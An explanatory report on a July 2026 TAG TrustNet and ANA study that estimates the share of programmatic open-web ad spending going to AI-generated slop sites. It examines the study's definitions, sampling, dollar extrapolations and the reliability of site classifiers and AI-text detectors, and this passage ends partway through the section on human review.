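# AI Slop in Programmatic Advertising: The July 2026 Study by TAG TrustNet and the Association of National Advertisers

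## How automated advertising pays websites, and who ran the study

On 28 July 2026 the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an advertising-industry body in Washington, published an estimate of how much advertising money goes to "AI slop", low-value web content that its owners mass-produce with AI to sell ads. TAG worked with the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), the trade association of companies that buy advertising, and the data firm Fiducia. They estimated that slop receives 1.3% to 2.4% of what advertisers spend through automated buying on the open web (TAG, 2026). The slop pages also scored better than ordinary pages on the industry's usual quality checks, and advertisers paid more for each impression that passed those checks.

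In what the industry calls programmatic advertising, software buys and sells ad space, usually in an auction that runs while a page loads. The open web is the part of the internet that people reach through a browser, as opposed to social media platforms, apps and internet-connected television.

### From an advertiser's budget to a web page

Suppose a running-shoe company has $10,000 to spend on ads. The company, or an agency working for it, puts the money into a demand-side platform (DSP), software that buyers use to bid for ad space. Google, Amazon and The Trade Desk each run one. The buyer sets a price limit and a target audience, and may also list sites to use or avoid.

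At the other end, the owner of a recipe site offers its empty ad slots through a supply-side platform (SSP), also called an exchange, such as Magnite, PubMatic or Index Exchange. When a reader opens a recipe, the SSP announces the slot to the DSPs, each DSP checks whether it suits any of its clients, and the winning bidder's ad loads with the page. SSPs often buy from other SSPs, and according to the ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), every extra reseller adds a fee and may stop the advertiser's site lists and fraud filters from working.

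Each display of an ad is called an impression. If the recipe page has six ad slots and one reader opens it once, the owner has up to six impressions to sell. Buyers and sellers quote prices per thousand impressions, or CPM ("cost per mille"). The median CPM was $4.42 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), a quarterly analysis of what participating advertisers paid and what they got. At that price, one impression costs less than half a cent.

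A verification firm, such as DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science, then runs code alongside the ad to check what the advertiser received. An impression is measurable if the code can collect the necessary data. A publisher that refuses the code sells unmeasurable impressions, even if its pages are good. An impression is viewable if the ad could be seen on screen under the industry's standard. An ad at the bottom of a recipe is measurable but not viewable if the reader never scrolls down to it. Invalid traffic (IVT) covers impressions that no person was there to see, such as those generated when a script repeatedly opens a page.

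The benchmark follows each dollar through these stages. In the first quarter of 2026, 25.9 cents of the average dollar that entered a DSP went to DSP and SSP fees, leaving about 74 cents for the sites. Of this, 30.8 cents paid for impressions that failed one of the benchmark's tests: 13.3 cents for ads that were not viewable, 1.1 cents for ads on sites that exist mainly to show ads, 0.2 cents for invalid traffic and, by subtraction, roughly 16 cents for impressions that could not be measured. The remaining 43.3 cents bought impressions that passed every test. ANA (2026) reported in August that this last share had risen to 45.1 cents in the second quarter, the highest so far.

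The ANA calls the 30.8 cents a loss of "media productivity". It is a loss to the advertiser, but the benchmark still counts it as revenue for the seller, so a site owner can earn money from an ad that nobody could see.

These shares are approximate. They leave out agency fees and the cost of serving the ads, so the advertiser's true yield is lower. The ANA also reports a fee share of 27.1% for the better-performing half of its advertisers and 29.5% for the worse-performing half. Both are higher than the 25.9% it reports for all advertisers together, so the overall figure cannot be a simple average.

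Advertisers can buy in two kinds of market. In the open marketplace, anyone with access to an exchange can bid without a prior agreement with the seller. In a private marketplace, the seller offers its slots to selected buyers at an agreed price. For example, the shoe company might pay a running magazine $8 per thousand impressions for space on its training pages. Private deals had a CPM of $7.77 in the first quarter of 2026, against $3.58 in the open marketplace. The higher price does not guarantee a hand-picked site. In its 2023 study, the ANA found that the average participant's private deals covered 16,500 sites, and that deals spanning more than 500 sites delivered about the same quality as the open marketplace at double the cost.

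Fiducia's *ANA Industry Benchmark Glossary of Key Terms* defines a made-for-advertising (MFA) site as one designed mainly to maximise ad revenue, often with low editorial value. Such a site typically crowds its pages with ads, reloads them often and pays for most of its visitors. In 2023, the ANA gave the example of Herald Weekly, which it described as an AI-generated MFA site whose name a buyer could mistake for that of a respected newspaper.

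The long tail is the very large number of small or unknown sites that each receive a little of the money. General Motors found in 2018 that its ads had run on more than 800,000 web properties. Of these, 28,000 carried 99% of the impressions, and the rest were the long tail. Advertisers in the 2023 study used an average of 44,000 sites, and one used 222,534. The biggest 3,000 sites carried 86% of all impressions. Advertisers' staff don't review every site, and when the ANA surveyed its members in autumn 2023, only 46% said their company tracked the number of sites in a typical campaign.

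### Why a site with cheap content and cheap visitors can pay

The owner of an MFA site spends little on content and pays to bring in visitors, while an established publisher spends heavily on content and hopes that readers will come by themselves. According to the ANA's 2023 study, buying visitors is the main cost of running an MFA site, usually through clickbait ads on social networks, in "recommended for you" boxes and even on the pages of reputable publishers. The owner profits if the ads a visitor sees bring in more than the owner paid to attract that visitor, a model the trade calls arbitrage.

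Some rough arithmetic shows why these sites carry so many ads. Suppose a site sells its slots at the open-marketplace price of $3.58 per thousand and keeps 74% of it. Each impression then earns the owner about a quarter of a cent. A page that shows five ads makes 1.3 cents from a visit, so if each visitor costs 5 cents, the owner loses money on every one. Now suppose the owner shows the same visitor 40 ads, by adding slots, by splitting the article into a slideshow and by reloading the slots every few seconds. The visit earns 10.6 cents and leaves a margin of 5.6 cents. (The 5 cents and the 40 ads are invented for the example, and the benchmark's price covers apps and television as well as websites, so a real site could do better or worse.)

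In March 2026 the verification firm DoubleVerify described a network of more than 200 AI slop sites that it named AutoBait, whose operators spent less than $2.25 on each article page, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026). With the margin in the example, such a page would pay for itself after about 40 visitors, so the cost of the article hardly matters. Mediaweek's *Inside AutoBait* reported that some pages held dozens of slides, with several ad slots that refreshed every few seconds, and that DoubleVerify estimated one article could create hundreds of chances to show an ad. The operators also got visitors more cheaply by using the history and existing traffic of older web addresses, and one of the sites had ties to a financial blogger who had died.

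Generative AI lowers the cost of content but does little to lower the cost of attracting visitors, which was already the larger expense for an MFA site. Cheaper text can therefore add only a limited amount to the profit on a single page. The bigger change is probably that people can create more sites, faster. Digiday reported that almost anyone could set up a slop site within days, with made-up authors and scraped text, and have ads running on it within a month or two. An advertiser that blocks bad sites by name has to find each new one before it can block it.

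Buyers' habits also help low-quality sites sell ad space. For the 2023 study, the investigations firm Kroll carried out 35 interviews, mostly with companies that sit between advertisers and publishers, and repeatedly heard that clients reward their buyers for keeping prices low. An agency consultant said that if one SSP charged 20% more than another for certain ad space, the consultant would drop the more expensive one without being able to tell what the extra money bought. Agencies' performance pay often depends on how much they save the client, which gives buyers little reason to ask why ad space on a page of slideshows is so easy to get.

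### The organisations behind the estimate

The ANA was founded in 1910. It has more than 1,600 member companies, which together own about 20,000 brands and spend $400 billion a year on marketing. In a dispute over wasted ad money, it represents the advertisers, who pay for the ads.

The ANA set up TAG with the Interactive Advertising Bureau and the 4A's, which represents advertising agencies. TAG sets standards for the industry, shares intelligence about threats and certifies companies that meet its rules. Its Certified Against Fraud programme began in 2016.

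TAG TrustNet is a joint project of TAG and Fiducia. It specifies which records DSPs, SSPs and verification firms should give advertisers, and it matches those records with one another on Fiducia's platform. For the slop study, Fiducia processed and combined the data and removed the advertisers' identities. The consultant Scott Cunningham carried out and drafted the analysis, and two outside companies, DeepSee and Mobian, classified the sites and pages.

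Some of these parties gain when advertisers worry about waste. Fiducia sells advertisers a licence for full access to their own matched data, which it says can make ad spending more than 20% more productive. TAG offers certification as a remedy for fraud and poor transparency. Neither interest makes the 2.4% estimate wrong, and a higher figure would have given advertisers more reason to worry. But the same organisations chose the study's question, held the data and published the results.

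### The benchmark

The data come from a project that the ANA began in April 2021, when it invited bids for a study of waste in programmatic advertising. Sixty-seven member companies wanted to take part, but only 44 got through the legal work, and only 21 obtained usable data from their suppliers. Several of the largest intermediaries, including The Trade Desk and Amazon, did not take part. TAG (2023) announced when the complete report came out that December that TAG TrustNet had supplied the detailed data and the analysis.

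The 21 companies had spent $123 million on 35.5 billion impressions between September 2022 and January 2023. Thirty-six cents of each dollar bought impressions that met the study's standards. Advertisers were then spending $88 billion a year on open-web programmatic advertising, and the ANA estimated that they could put $22 billion of it to better use. (The ANA included connected television in the $88 billion, so it used "open web" more broadly than the slop study does.) In 2024 the ANA, TAG TrustNet and Fiducia turned the one-off study into the quarterly benchmark.

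Both the study and the benchmark use log-level data, which are records of single impressions, not campaign totals. A DSP's record of an impression shows when and where the ad ran and what the advertiser paid. The verification firm's record of the same impression shows whether the ad was measurable and viewable, and whether the visitor seemed to be human. Fiducia joins the two using an identification number that both records carry. Without the join, the shoe company can look up what it paid and how many of its ads were viewable, but not what it paid for the viewable ones. With the joined records, it can also take another company's list of MFA sites or slop sites, mark the matching impressions, and add up their cost. The slop estimate uses this method.

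In the first quarter of 2026, 86 companies were taking part in the benchmark, meaning they had asked their suppliers for the records. The suppliers of 66 companies had agreed, and those companies contributed data on 20.9 billion impressions that cost $160 million. Connected television accounted for 47.5% of the spending and the web for 42.3%, or about $68 million. Most of the rest went to mobile apps. The data doesn't cover social media. TAG TrustNet keeps a register of which companies give advertisers impression-level records, and it lists Meta, TikTok, Pinterest, Snapchat, LinkedIn and X as "unknown".

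The data set is large but covers only a small part of the market. At $160 million a quarter, the spending comes to $640 million a year, less than 1% of the ANA's 2023 estimate of $88 billion. The companies also volunteered, and an advertiser willing to extract its records from a dozen suppliers probably watches its spending more closely than most and may buy less junk. The group is also changing quickly. Only 35 companies had contributed data in the last quarter of 2025, so nearly half of the 66 were new. In May, ANA (2026) announced that the MFA share of spending had risen to 1.1%, after a year between 0.4% and 0.6%, and named AI slop as an emerging subtype. Some of that rise may have come from the newcomers' buying habits rather than from any change in the web.

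## How the study defined and measured AI slop

Fiducia needed a definition of which pages were slop before it could add up what the 66 advertisers had paid for it. TAG based its definition on interviews with companies that rate websites and ad space for advertisers, and calls it an "emerging consensus". In its press release, TAG did not name the companies or say how many it interviewed.

### The definition and its exceptions

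TAG defines AI slop as low-value content mass-produced, mainly with AI, to make money, with "little or no human input, originality, or audience value". The companies it interviewed mentioned "zero originality", "semantic shallowness" and "content that cannot demonstrate what the human author contributed". TAG also says slop falls below a "premium content experience threshold", but the press release includes no scale for measuring this.

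None of the companies treated a page as slop merely because AI had made it. TAG lists five kinds of AI-assisted content that do not count:

- summaries of data, such as box scores and recaps of company earnings
- editorial content that a person edits and gives an original perspective
- high-quality products built around AI, such as the chatbot service Character.AI
- aggregators that are open about their use of AI
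- tools that run on AI, such as graphic-design software and organisers

Only some of these exceptions follow from the definition. Edited articles have human input, and a design tool is hardly "content". But a machine-written box score has no human input or originality, and an aggregator repeats other people's work. The box score is exempt because readers get something from it, and the aggregator because its owner is honest about the method. The third exception is close to circular, since it excuses high-quality products from a definition of low-value content. Whether something counts as slop therefore depends mostly on its "value", which is probably the hardest part of the definition to measure.

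Accuracy is not part of the study's definition of AI slop, although Julie Weitzner of the ANA told Adweek that slop producers want content up quickly "regardless of accuracy and legitimacy" (Ostwal, 2026, *AI Slop Is Fooling Advertisers' Verification Tools*). A page can be correct in every detail and still be slop, and errors alone do not make a human-written page slop.

Two hypothetical pages show how the definition works. The first, "31 Short Haircuts That Take Ten Years Off", meets every part of it. A language model wrote the captions, an image generator made pictures of 31 nonexistent women, and the byline names a fictitious author. The owner published 4,000 similar pages that month on 20 sites with the same layout, and nobody read this one before it went online. Some of the haircuts are physically impossible, so readers could not get them from a hairdresser.

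The second page is a report of a high school basketball game. Software turned the official scorer's numbers into four paragraphs, and no editor looked at them. The local news site that published the report puts out 300 like it every weekend and sells ads on all of them. The page is also mass-produced, machine-written, unoriginal and meant to earn money. It still falls outside the definition because it is a data summary, and a parent who missed the game can use it to find out who won and how many points their daughter scored.

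The two pages differ mainly in how useful they are to a reader, and even that difference can easily blur. If the news site started publishing five reworded versions of each game report to attract more search traffic, each version would still summarize the data accurately, but four would exist only to sell ads. It is unclear from the published definition whether those four would count as AI slop.

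A company that classifies pages also has to guess why the owner published a page and whether anyone edited it, because the finished page doesn't show either. The phrase "cannot demonstrate" puts the burden of proof on the publisher, so a dull article by a real but anonymous writer could be classified as slop.

### DeepSee's count of whole sites

Two companies then used different methods to identify slop in the benchmark's records. DeepSee classified domains, which are the addresses of whole websites, such as example.com. The ANA was already using DeepSee's definition of made-for-advertising sites in early 2025.

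Once DeepSee had labelled a domain as slop, every impression on it counted as slop, whichever page it ran on.

DeepSee's classification covered $33.97 million of what TAG calls matched open-web spending, and 2.4% of that went to slop domains. That is about $815,000 over three months. ("Matched" normally refers to Fiducia's joined records.)

This method can count every matched impression on a classified site, so it needs no sample. It also fits how advertisers usually block sites, by domain. But it can overcount or undercount spending on sites that mix slop with human work. Suppose advertisers spend $1,000 on a site where AI slideshows earn $600 and a human columnist's articles earn $400. If DeepSee labels the domain as slop, the study counts the full $1,000, which is $400 too much. If DeepSee clears the domain because of the columnist, the study misses the $600 spent on slop. TAG did not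 explain in its press release how much of a site had to be slop before DeepSee labelled the whole domain.

### Mobian's check of single pages

Mobian evaluated pages as "rendered", meaning as a browser displays them after running their code and loading the text and pictures. This matters for sites that load their content piece by piece, because the raw code may contain little of what a visitor sees. Mobian flagged pages that looked like slop, and people then checked the flags.

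The study covered 233 million URLs (the addresses of individual pages), 4.45 billion impressions and $14.84 million in spending. About $193,000 of that spending, or 1.3%, went to slop. On the mixed site above, a perfect page-level method would count exactly $600 as slop spending.

TAG reports "30,000 plus" page-level evaluations. These pages were most likely a sample of all 233 million, or about one page in every 7,800. Software may instead have scored every page, with the 30,000 evaluations serving as a closer check. But TAG published a confidence interval with the 1.3%, which makes sense only if some part of the work relied on a sample.

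If human reviewers check only the pages that Mobian flagged, they can remove false alarms but cannot find slop that Mobian missed.

### What the confidence interval implies about the sample

The 99% confidence interval for Mobian's estimate runs from 0.98% to 1.56%, or from about $145,000 to $232,000 of the $14.84 million. If Mobian drew new samples in the same way again and again, and calculated an interval from each, about 99 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true share. (Researchers more often report 95% intervals, which are narrower. Here one would run from roughly 1.05% to 1.49%.)

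The width of the interval gives a clue about the sampling. For a simple random sample, in which every page has the same chance of selection, the distance from the middle of a 99% interval to either end is approximately

2.576 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share of slop and *n* is the number of pages. The published interval has its middle at 1.27% and extends 0.29 percentage points each way. With those values, the formula gives an *n* of about 9,900. A simple random sample of 30,000 pages would have produced a tighter interval, from about 1.10% to 1.44%.

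So the 30,000 evaluations gave only as much precision as 10,000 random ones would have. This doesn't point to a mistake, because even a good sample of web pages should probably lose some precision, for at least two reasons.

One problem is weighting, because the study had to measure the share of money that went to slop, which can be very different from the share of pages. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pages are slop, and advertisers spend $1 on each slop page and $4 on each of the others. Slop then makes up 5% of the pages but only 1.3% of the spending ($50 out of $3,850). A researcher who picks pages at random has to give more weight to pages with more spending, and the result then depends heavily on a few pages, which widens the interval around the estimate. Slideshows add to the problem because each slide can have its own URL, so a sample drawn evenly from a list of URLs would contain too many slideshow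 pages.

The other is clustering. Pages from the same site tend to resemble one another, so the tenth page from a site adds less information than the first. To account for this, statisticians divide the number of pages by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of pages taken from each site and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. With five pages per site and an *r* of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 30,000 pages give about as much information as 10,000 independent ones. These values are invented, but they show that ordinary clustering would account for the whole gap. Mobian may instead have based the estimate on only some of its evaluations.

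TAG's press release does not describe how Mobian chose or weighted the pages. This omission matters more than the width of the interval. If Mobian took extra pages from suspicious-looking sites and didn't correct for it, 1.3% would be too high, and the interval would not reflect that error. If it drew pages in proportion to the money spent on them, the estimate would need little correction. The 1.3% estimate is as precise as one from a random sample of 9,900 pages, which would contain only about 125 slop pages because slop is rare in this data.

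The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for pages that Mobian or the human checkers misjudged. TAG calls the analysis "statistically rigorous", and the interval supports that description only for sampling error. PPC Land, a trade news site, pointed out that earlier figures for slop in programmatic spending relied on vendors' estimates and case studies, so even one published interval is an advance.

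### Why 1.3% and 2.4% are not bounds

TAG calls 1.3% the "lower bound" and 2.4% the "upper bound", but neither is a bound in the statistical sense, which is a value that the true figure cannot pass if the stated assumptions hold. Mobian's interval goes down to 0.98%, which is below the "lower bound". The 2.4% has no published interval, and nothing in the method prevents the true share from being higher.

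They are two estimates, made with different units and from different amounts of money. If Mobian's $14.84 million lies entirely within DeepSee's $33.97 million, then both could be exactly right. Take Mobian's $193,000 of slop away from DeepSee's $815,000, and $622,000 is left in the remaining $19.13 million. That is 3.3%. On this reading, the money that Mobian did not examine simply went to worse sites. (TAG says that both companies worked from the same underlying dataset, which does not quite establish that one subset contains the other.)

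The two companies may also have disagreed about the same sites. DeepSee may have labeled whole domains as slop where Mobian would have cleared many pages, or Mobian's human checkers may have been stricter about what to call slop.

Fiducia could test why the two estimates differ by applying DeepSee's labels to Mobian's $14.84 million alone. A result near 1.3% would mean the two methods produce similar totals and the gap comes from the choice of subset. A result near 2.4% would mean they classify the same spending differently. TAG's press release reported no such comparison. Without one, the distance between 1.3% and 2.4% is a poor guide to the estimate's uncertainty, and the true share for all web spending in the benchmark could be outside that range.

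Summaries of the study left out some of these details. TAG put "up to 2.4%" in the headline of its download page. The Alliance for Audited Media, which certifies publishers' use of AI, gave only the higher figure, "as much as 2.4%", in *What Advertisers and Publishers Should Know about the New Study that Quantifies* (2026). EMARKETER's *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising and ad quality* gave the full range, 1.3% to 2.4% of "measured" open-web spending. TAG uses the word "measured" in its methodology note but not in its headline.

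### How much of the web the sample represents

The benchmark recorded about $68 million of web spending in the first quarter of 2026. DeepSee measured 50% of that spending, and Mobian measured 22%. Neither company's figure covers the other $34 million or so.

That money could change the result considerably. If none of it went to slop, DeepSee's $815,000 would be 1.2% of all the benchmark's web spending. If it went to slop at twice the rate DeepSee found, the overall share would be 3.6%. There is no strong reason to expect either. An impression can drop out because a respectable publisher refuses the verification firm's code, which would lower slop's share of the missing spending, or because an obscure seller passes on incomplete records, which would raise it.

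How well the benchmark represents the rest of the market depends more on which advertisers took part than on the number of pages. The participants volunteered and are not a cross-section of advertisers. Consumer-goods companies were the largest group in early 2025, at 28% of participants. Small businesses that buy a few hundred dollars' worth of ads without an agency or verification firm are probably rare or absent.

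ANA figures are consistent with the suspicion that these advertisers buy less low-quality ad space than most. The share of spending that went to made-for-advertising sites fell from 15% in its 2023 study to 0.4% in the early 2025 benchmark. Most slop sites also count as made-for-advertising sites, so companies that block made-for-advertising sites will block much of the slop too. An advertiser that hasn't blocked them could easily have a higher share of slop than the study found.

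Evaluating more pages would give Mobian a more precise figure for what these companies bought, but it would not show whether that figure applies to other companies. That depends on how many advertisers took part and how much they differ. At most 66 took part, and their individual shares of slop ranged from 0.11% to 13.84%. With a spread that wide, one or two large advertisers joining or leaving could shift the overall share by more than the width of Mobian's interval.

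If the companies classified the pages correctly, the true share for the whole open web is therefore more likely to be above the study's range than below it, though the size of the bias is harder to guess.

### From percentages to dollars

The study observed less than $1 million of spending on slop, but the figures in the press coverage were much larger. Mike Zaneis, TAG's chief executive, told Adweek that "there could be billions of dollars at stake", and Ostwal noted that he did not share how TAG had arrived at that. In its July newsletter, TAG (2026) quoted a different version of the article, in which Zaneis cautioned that TAG had not yet estimated the spending on the sites it had identified. His remark was a guess, but readers can test it by multiplying the study's percentages by the size of the market.

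It is hard to know which market the study's range should be applied to. Adweek cited an EMARKETER projection that US programmatic display advertising would exceed $40.78 billion in 2026. Applying the study's range to that total gives $530 million to $980 million.

Adweek called the $40.78 billion a total for US programmatic display, but the figure almost certainly covers only part of it. The Interactive Advertising Bureau put US programmatic revenue at $162.4 billion for 2025, according to WrittenlyHub's *US Digital Advertising Hits a Record $294.6B, With Creators at the Center* (2026). EMARKETER's (2026) broadest series includes ads on social networks and connected television. Bourne (2026) reported in *US Programmatic Advertising Forecast and Ad Tech Trends H2 2026* that direct deals between buyers and sellers account for 76.3% of that series' total, but only 50.4% when social media is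 excluded. If EMARKETER treats all social advertising as direct, those percentages imply that social media makes up about half of the total.

EMARKETER (2026) has a separate series that counts only ads sold on independent exchanges outside the "walled gardens", the industry's term for large platforms that sell their own ad space. The $40.78 billion may come from this series or a similar one, but EMARKETER shows the amounts only to clients, so the match is uncertain. Such a series would be closer to the open web, though it could still include apps and connected television, where the study did not measure slop. If web pages received 42.3% of the money, as in the benchmark, the estimate would fall to between $220 million and $410 million.

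The other available total is the ANA's $104 billion valuation of what it called the "global open web programmatic marketplace" in 2024. That label is misleading. The ANA doubled a $52 billion estimate for the United States by the research firm Madison and Wall, assuming that the world market is twice the size of the American one. The total also covers mobile advertising, connected television, digital billboards and audio, so it includes some ads that cannot appear on web pages. Applying the study's range to this total gives $1.4 billion to $2.5 billion, which would make "billions" look reasonable.

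Web pages received 54.9% of the benchmark's spending in early 2025 and 42.3% a year later. Each share gives a possible correction, and the table shows the effect of each.

| Total | What it covers | At 1.3% | At 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40.78 billion, US, 2026, cited by Ostwal | Programmatic display, exact scope unclear | $0.53 billion | $0.98 billion |
| $104 billion, global, 2024, from the ANA | Web, mobile, connected television, billboards, audio | $1.35 billion | $2.50 billion |
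| $57.1 billion (54.9% of the global total) | Rough estimate for web pages | $0.74 billion | $1.37 billion |
| $44.0 billion (42.3% of the global total) | Rough estimate for web pages | $0.57 billion | $1.06 billion |

The last two rows are the most relevant. They give a worldwide amount of between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion a year, assuming that advertisers everywhere divide their spending as the benchmark's advertisers do. Growth since 2024 would probably not change this range much. Madison and Wall forecast in December 2025 that programmatic spending would rise by 4.4% in 2026, with increases of 26% for open connected television and 30% each for audio and billboards, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2025). If those categories are growing so much faster than the total, spending on web pages must be growing more slowly than 4.4%, or shrinking.

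Slop websites would have to receive between 3.5% and 4.5% of web spending to take in even $2 billion a year, and both of the study's estimates are lower. Zaneis could still be right if advertisers outside the benchmark buy much more slop than the volunteers do. That is plausible, but the study did not measure it.

Zaneis was speaking of websites, and the benchmark has no spending data from social platforms. Including social media could also push the amount into the billions, since US social advertising alone brought in $117.7 billion in 2025.

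## How far the classifications can be trusted

No list of correct answers exists for slop, so nobody can check DeepSee's and Mobian's classifications against one. TAG gave no error rate for either company in its press release. The best evidence on how often they might be wrong comes from tests of people and software doing similar work.

### Three judgements in one label

Classifying a page as AI slop means judging that AI wrote it, that readers get little from it, and that its owner published it for ad revenue. Each of these can be true without the others. Parents may want to read a basketball report written by AI, for example, and a freelancer can write a worthless list of haircuts without using AI.

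The advertising industry has had the most practice at judging a site owner's purpose. Jounce Media keeps a list of MFA sites. According to Digiday, it adds a site that depends on paid traffic twice as much as the average site, has at least double the usual density of ads, or carries ads that are at least 50% less likely to lead to a sale. None of these tests requires reading the site's articles.

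*Proactive Ad Fraud Detection*, an undated paper from DeepSee, describes a system that starts from similar evidence. It scores sites by where their visitors come from, whether their pages open as pop-ups, and how often parts of a page reload. It also looks for sites with matching ads.txt files, which are public lists of the companies allowed to sell a site's ad space. Two sites with identical files collect their money through the same accounts, so they probably have the same owner. These signals are useful for working out a site's purpose, but they can't show who wrote its text.

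DeepSee has since begun to label AI text too. In August 2025 it classed 70% of about 20,000 sites as content farms and 67% of the content on those sites as AI-generated, according to Digiday's *AI slop myths, debunked*. TAG did not explain in its press release how DeepSee combines the two judgements into a slop label. DeepSee's block list grew from 17,124 domains in June 2024 to 108,270 in May 2025, according to Digiday's *WTF is AI slop doing to warp media metrics?* That is about 270 new domains a day, so software must do most of the labelling.

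Of the two methods, Mobian's comes closer to judging a page's value. Mobian examined rendered pages, so it could assess text, pictures and layout together, and the people who checked its flags could consider whether a page was useful to readers. But TAG did not say whether Mobian used an AI-text detector or what instructions the checkers followed.

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, has published more specific criteria for its list of "AI content farms". A site qualifies if a detector finds that AI produced a substantial part of its content, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. Analysts then remove false positives. NewsGuard's label is easier to apply than TAG's because nobody has to judge the quality of the writing.

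### How often people and companies agree

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tested whether people agree on what is slop. They wrote a guide from 19 experts' definitions and gave three professional copy-editors the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers to search queries. The editors first decided whether each text was slop, and they agreed about as often as they would by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa can look too low when one answer is much rarer than the other, but a measure that allows for this reached only 0.07 to 0.21.

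The editors agreed more on which passages were bad than on whether a whole article was slop. In the news articles, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with another's marks. The editors apparently had different ideas of how much bad writing makes a whole article slop.

Three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, did badly at the same task. The editors had labelled about a third of the texts as slop, but the models labelled only 3% to 8%, and each model caught at most 12% of the texts the editors had labelled as slop. Current models may do better. Slop websites should also be easier to recognise than these texts, which lacked clues such as cloned layouts, invented authors or dozens of ads.

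Companies that rate web pages also disagree with one another. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, a 2026 conference paper by Smith, Grossman and colleagues, compared "brand safety" ratings, which warn advertisers about pages on subjects such as violence or drugs. Five of the six researchers work at the New Jersey Institute of Technology and the sixth at DeepSee. They collected 4,352 articles from 51 popular news domains and found ratings by DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) or Oracle for 3,219 of them. Only 672 articles had ratings from more than one company. Where two companies had rated an article, they disagreed 23% of the time on whether it was safe. All three companies had rated 89 articles, and they failed to agree on 42% of those.

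The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

DoubleVerify and IAS disagreed on 37.2% of the 94 articles that both rated. If they had assigned the same labels at random, they would have disagreed on about 46%, so alpha is 1 − 37.2/46, or 0.19. Alpha was 0.42 for IAS and Oracle, and 0.53 for Oracle and DoubleVerify. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8 and treat 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

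Some of the ratings were plainly wrong. IAS rated an article about Samsung phones as high risk for drugs. DoubleVerify did not flag "Death & Injury" in an article that reported 9 dead and 2,750 injured by exploding pagers.

The study has weaknesses. IAS usually gives no overall verdict, so the researchers counted an article as unsafe if IAS had flagged it in any of 29 categories. Because Oracle has only 10 categories, this method would produce some disagreement even if both companies read every article correctly. But when the researchers compared only matching categories, the companies still disagreed in 63% of the cases where at least one had raised a flag. All 89 articles with three ratings came from Forbes. DeepSee also sells site ratings, so it could benefit if bigger firms did poorly, although the researchers published their data.

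The comparison between IAS and Oracle is the most useful one for the slop study because it shows that two companies can report similar totals while often disagreeing about what to flag. Across the matching categories, Oracle raised 150 flags and IAS raised 141, but they agreed on only 75. TAG describes DeepSee's and Mobian's results as "consistent", but that description also concerns totals, so the two companies could have arrived at 2.4% and 1.3% while flagging largely different pages. Slop is also a vaguer category than most of those in the brand-safety study, since a lack of originality is harder to recognise than a death toll.

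### Why most flags can be wrong when slop is rare

When a detector looks for something rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if its error rate is low. In 2025 the search-marketing firm Graphite tested the AI-text detector Surfer on articles Graphite had generated with GPT-4o and on articles from before ChatGPT, which people had probably written. Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of the older articles and missed 0.6% of the AI ones, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*.

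Suppose a slop detector with the same error rates examines 10,000 pages, of which 130 (1.3%) are slop.

| | Slop | Not slop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 129 | 415 | 544 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,455 | 9,456 |
| Total | 130 | 9,870 | 10,000 |

The detector finds nearly all the slop, but 415 of its 544 flags, about three in four, are wrong. Counting the flags would give a slop share of 5.4%, four times the true figure.

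These error rates are for Surfer, which is meant to detect AI authorship rather than slop. Detectors have also improved. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (November 2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the human documents and caught 96.7% of those written entirely by AI. Not every tool is that accurate. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that an open detector's uncorrected results put the share of AI pages from before late 2022 well above their corrected estimate, partly because of false positives.

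The choice of tool therefore greatly affects how many pages are wrongly flagged. A slop detector as accurate as Pangram 4.1 would correctly flag about 126 of the 10,000 pages and wrongly flag almost none, while one with Surfer's error rates would wrongly flag 415.

A small test cannot show whether a company's detector has a low enough false-positive rate for its flags to be trusted. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. But a detector with a false-positive rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 200 human texts. If 1.3% of pages were slop, more than half of that detector's flags would be wrong.

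Partly AI-written text is harder to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the count included "mixed" labels and low-confidence results. Rewording causes the opposite error, in which AI text passes as human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram's high scores for AI text largely disappeared after the text was "humanized", or rewritten to seem less like AI. Slop producers would have reason to humanize their text if advertisers began to block AI text.

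Even a perfect detector of AI text would be a poor detector of slop. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of the web pages that crawlers can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. If that were also true of pages with ads, and 1.3% of them were slop, about 95% of the AI pages would not be slop. (The 1.3% is a share of spending and the 24% a share of pages, so this is only a rough comparison.)

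Using page templates as a warning sign has the same weakness. TAG reported that 30.0% of slop came from templated sites, compared with 1.2% of clean inventory. If these are shares of spending and slop receives 2.4% of the total, then about 62% of the money spent on templated sites goes to clean inventory. *From Transparency to Explainability* (Azad, 2025), written for the ad-fraud detection company HUMAN, a rival vendor, similarly notes that a repetitive structure may be AI junk or "simply a publisher's CMS template" (the layout that a site's publishing software applies to every page).

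### What human checkers can and cannot fix

In the example with Surfer's error rates, human reviewers who judged all 544 flagged pages correctly would reject 415 flags and keep 129, and the estimate would fall from 5.4% to 1.29%. So Mobian could have started with a fairly inaccurate detector and still reached a good estimate.

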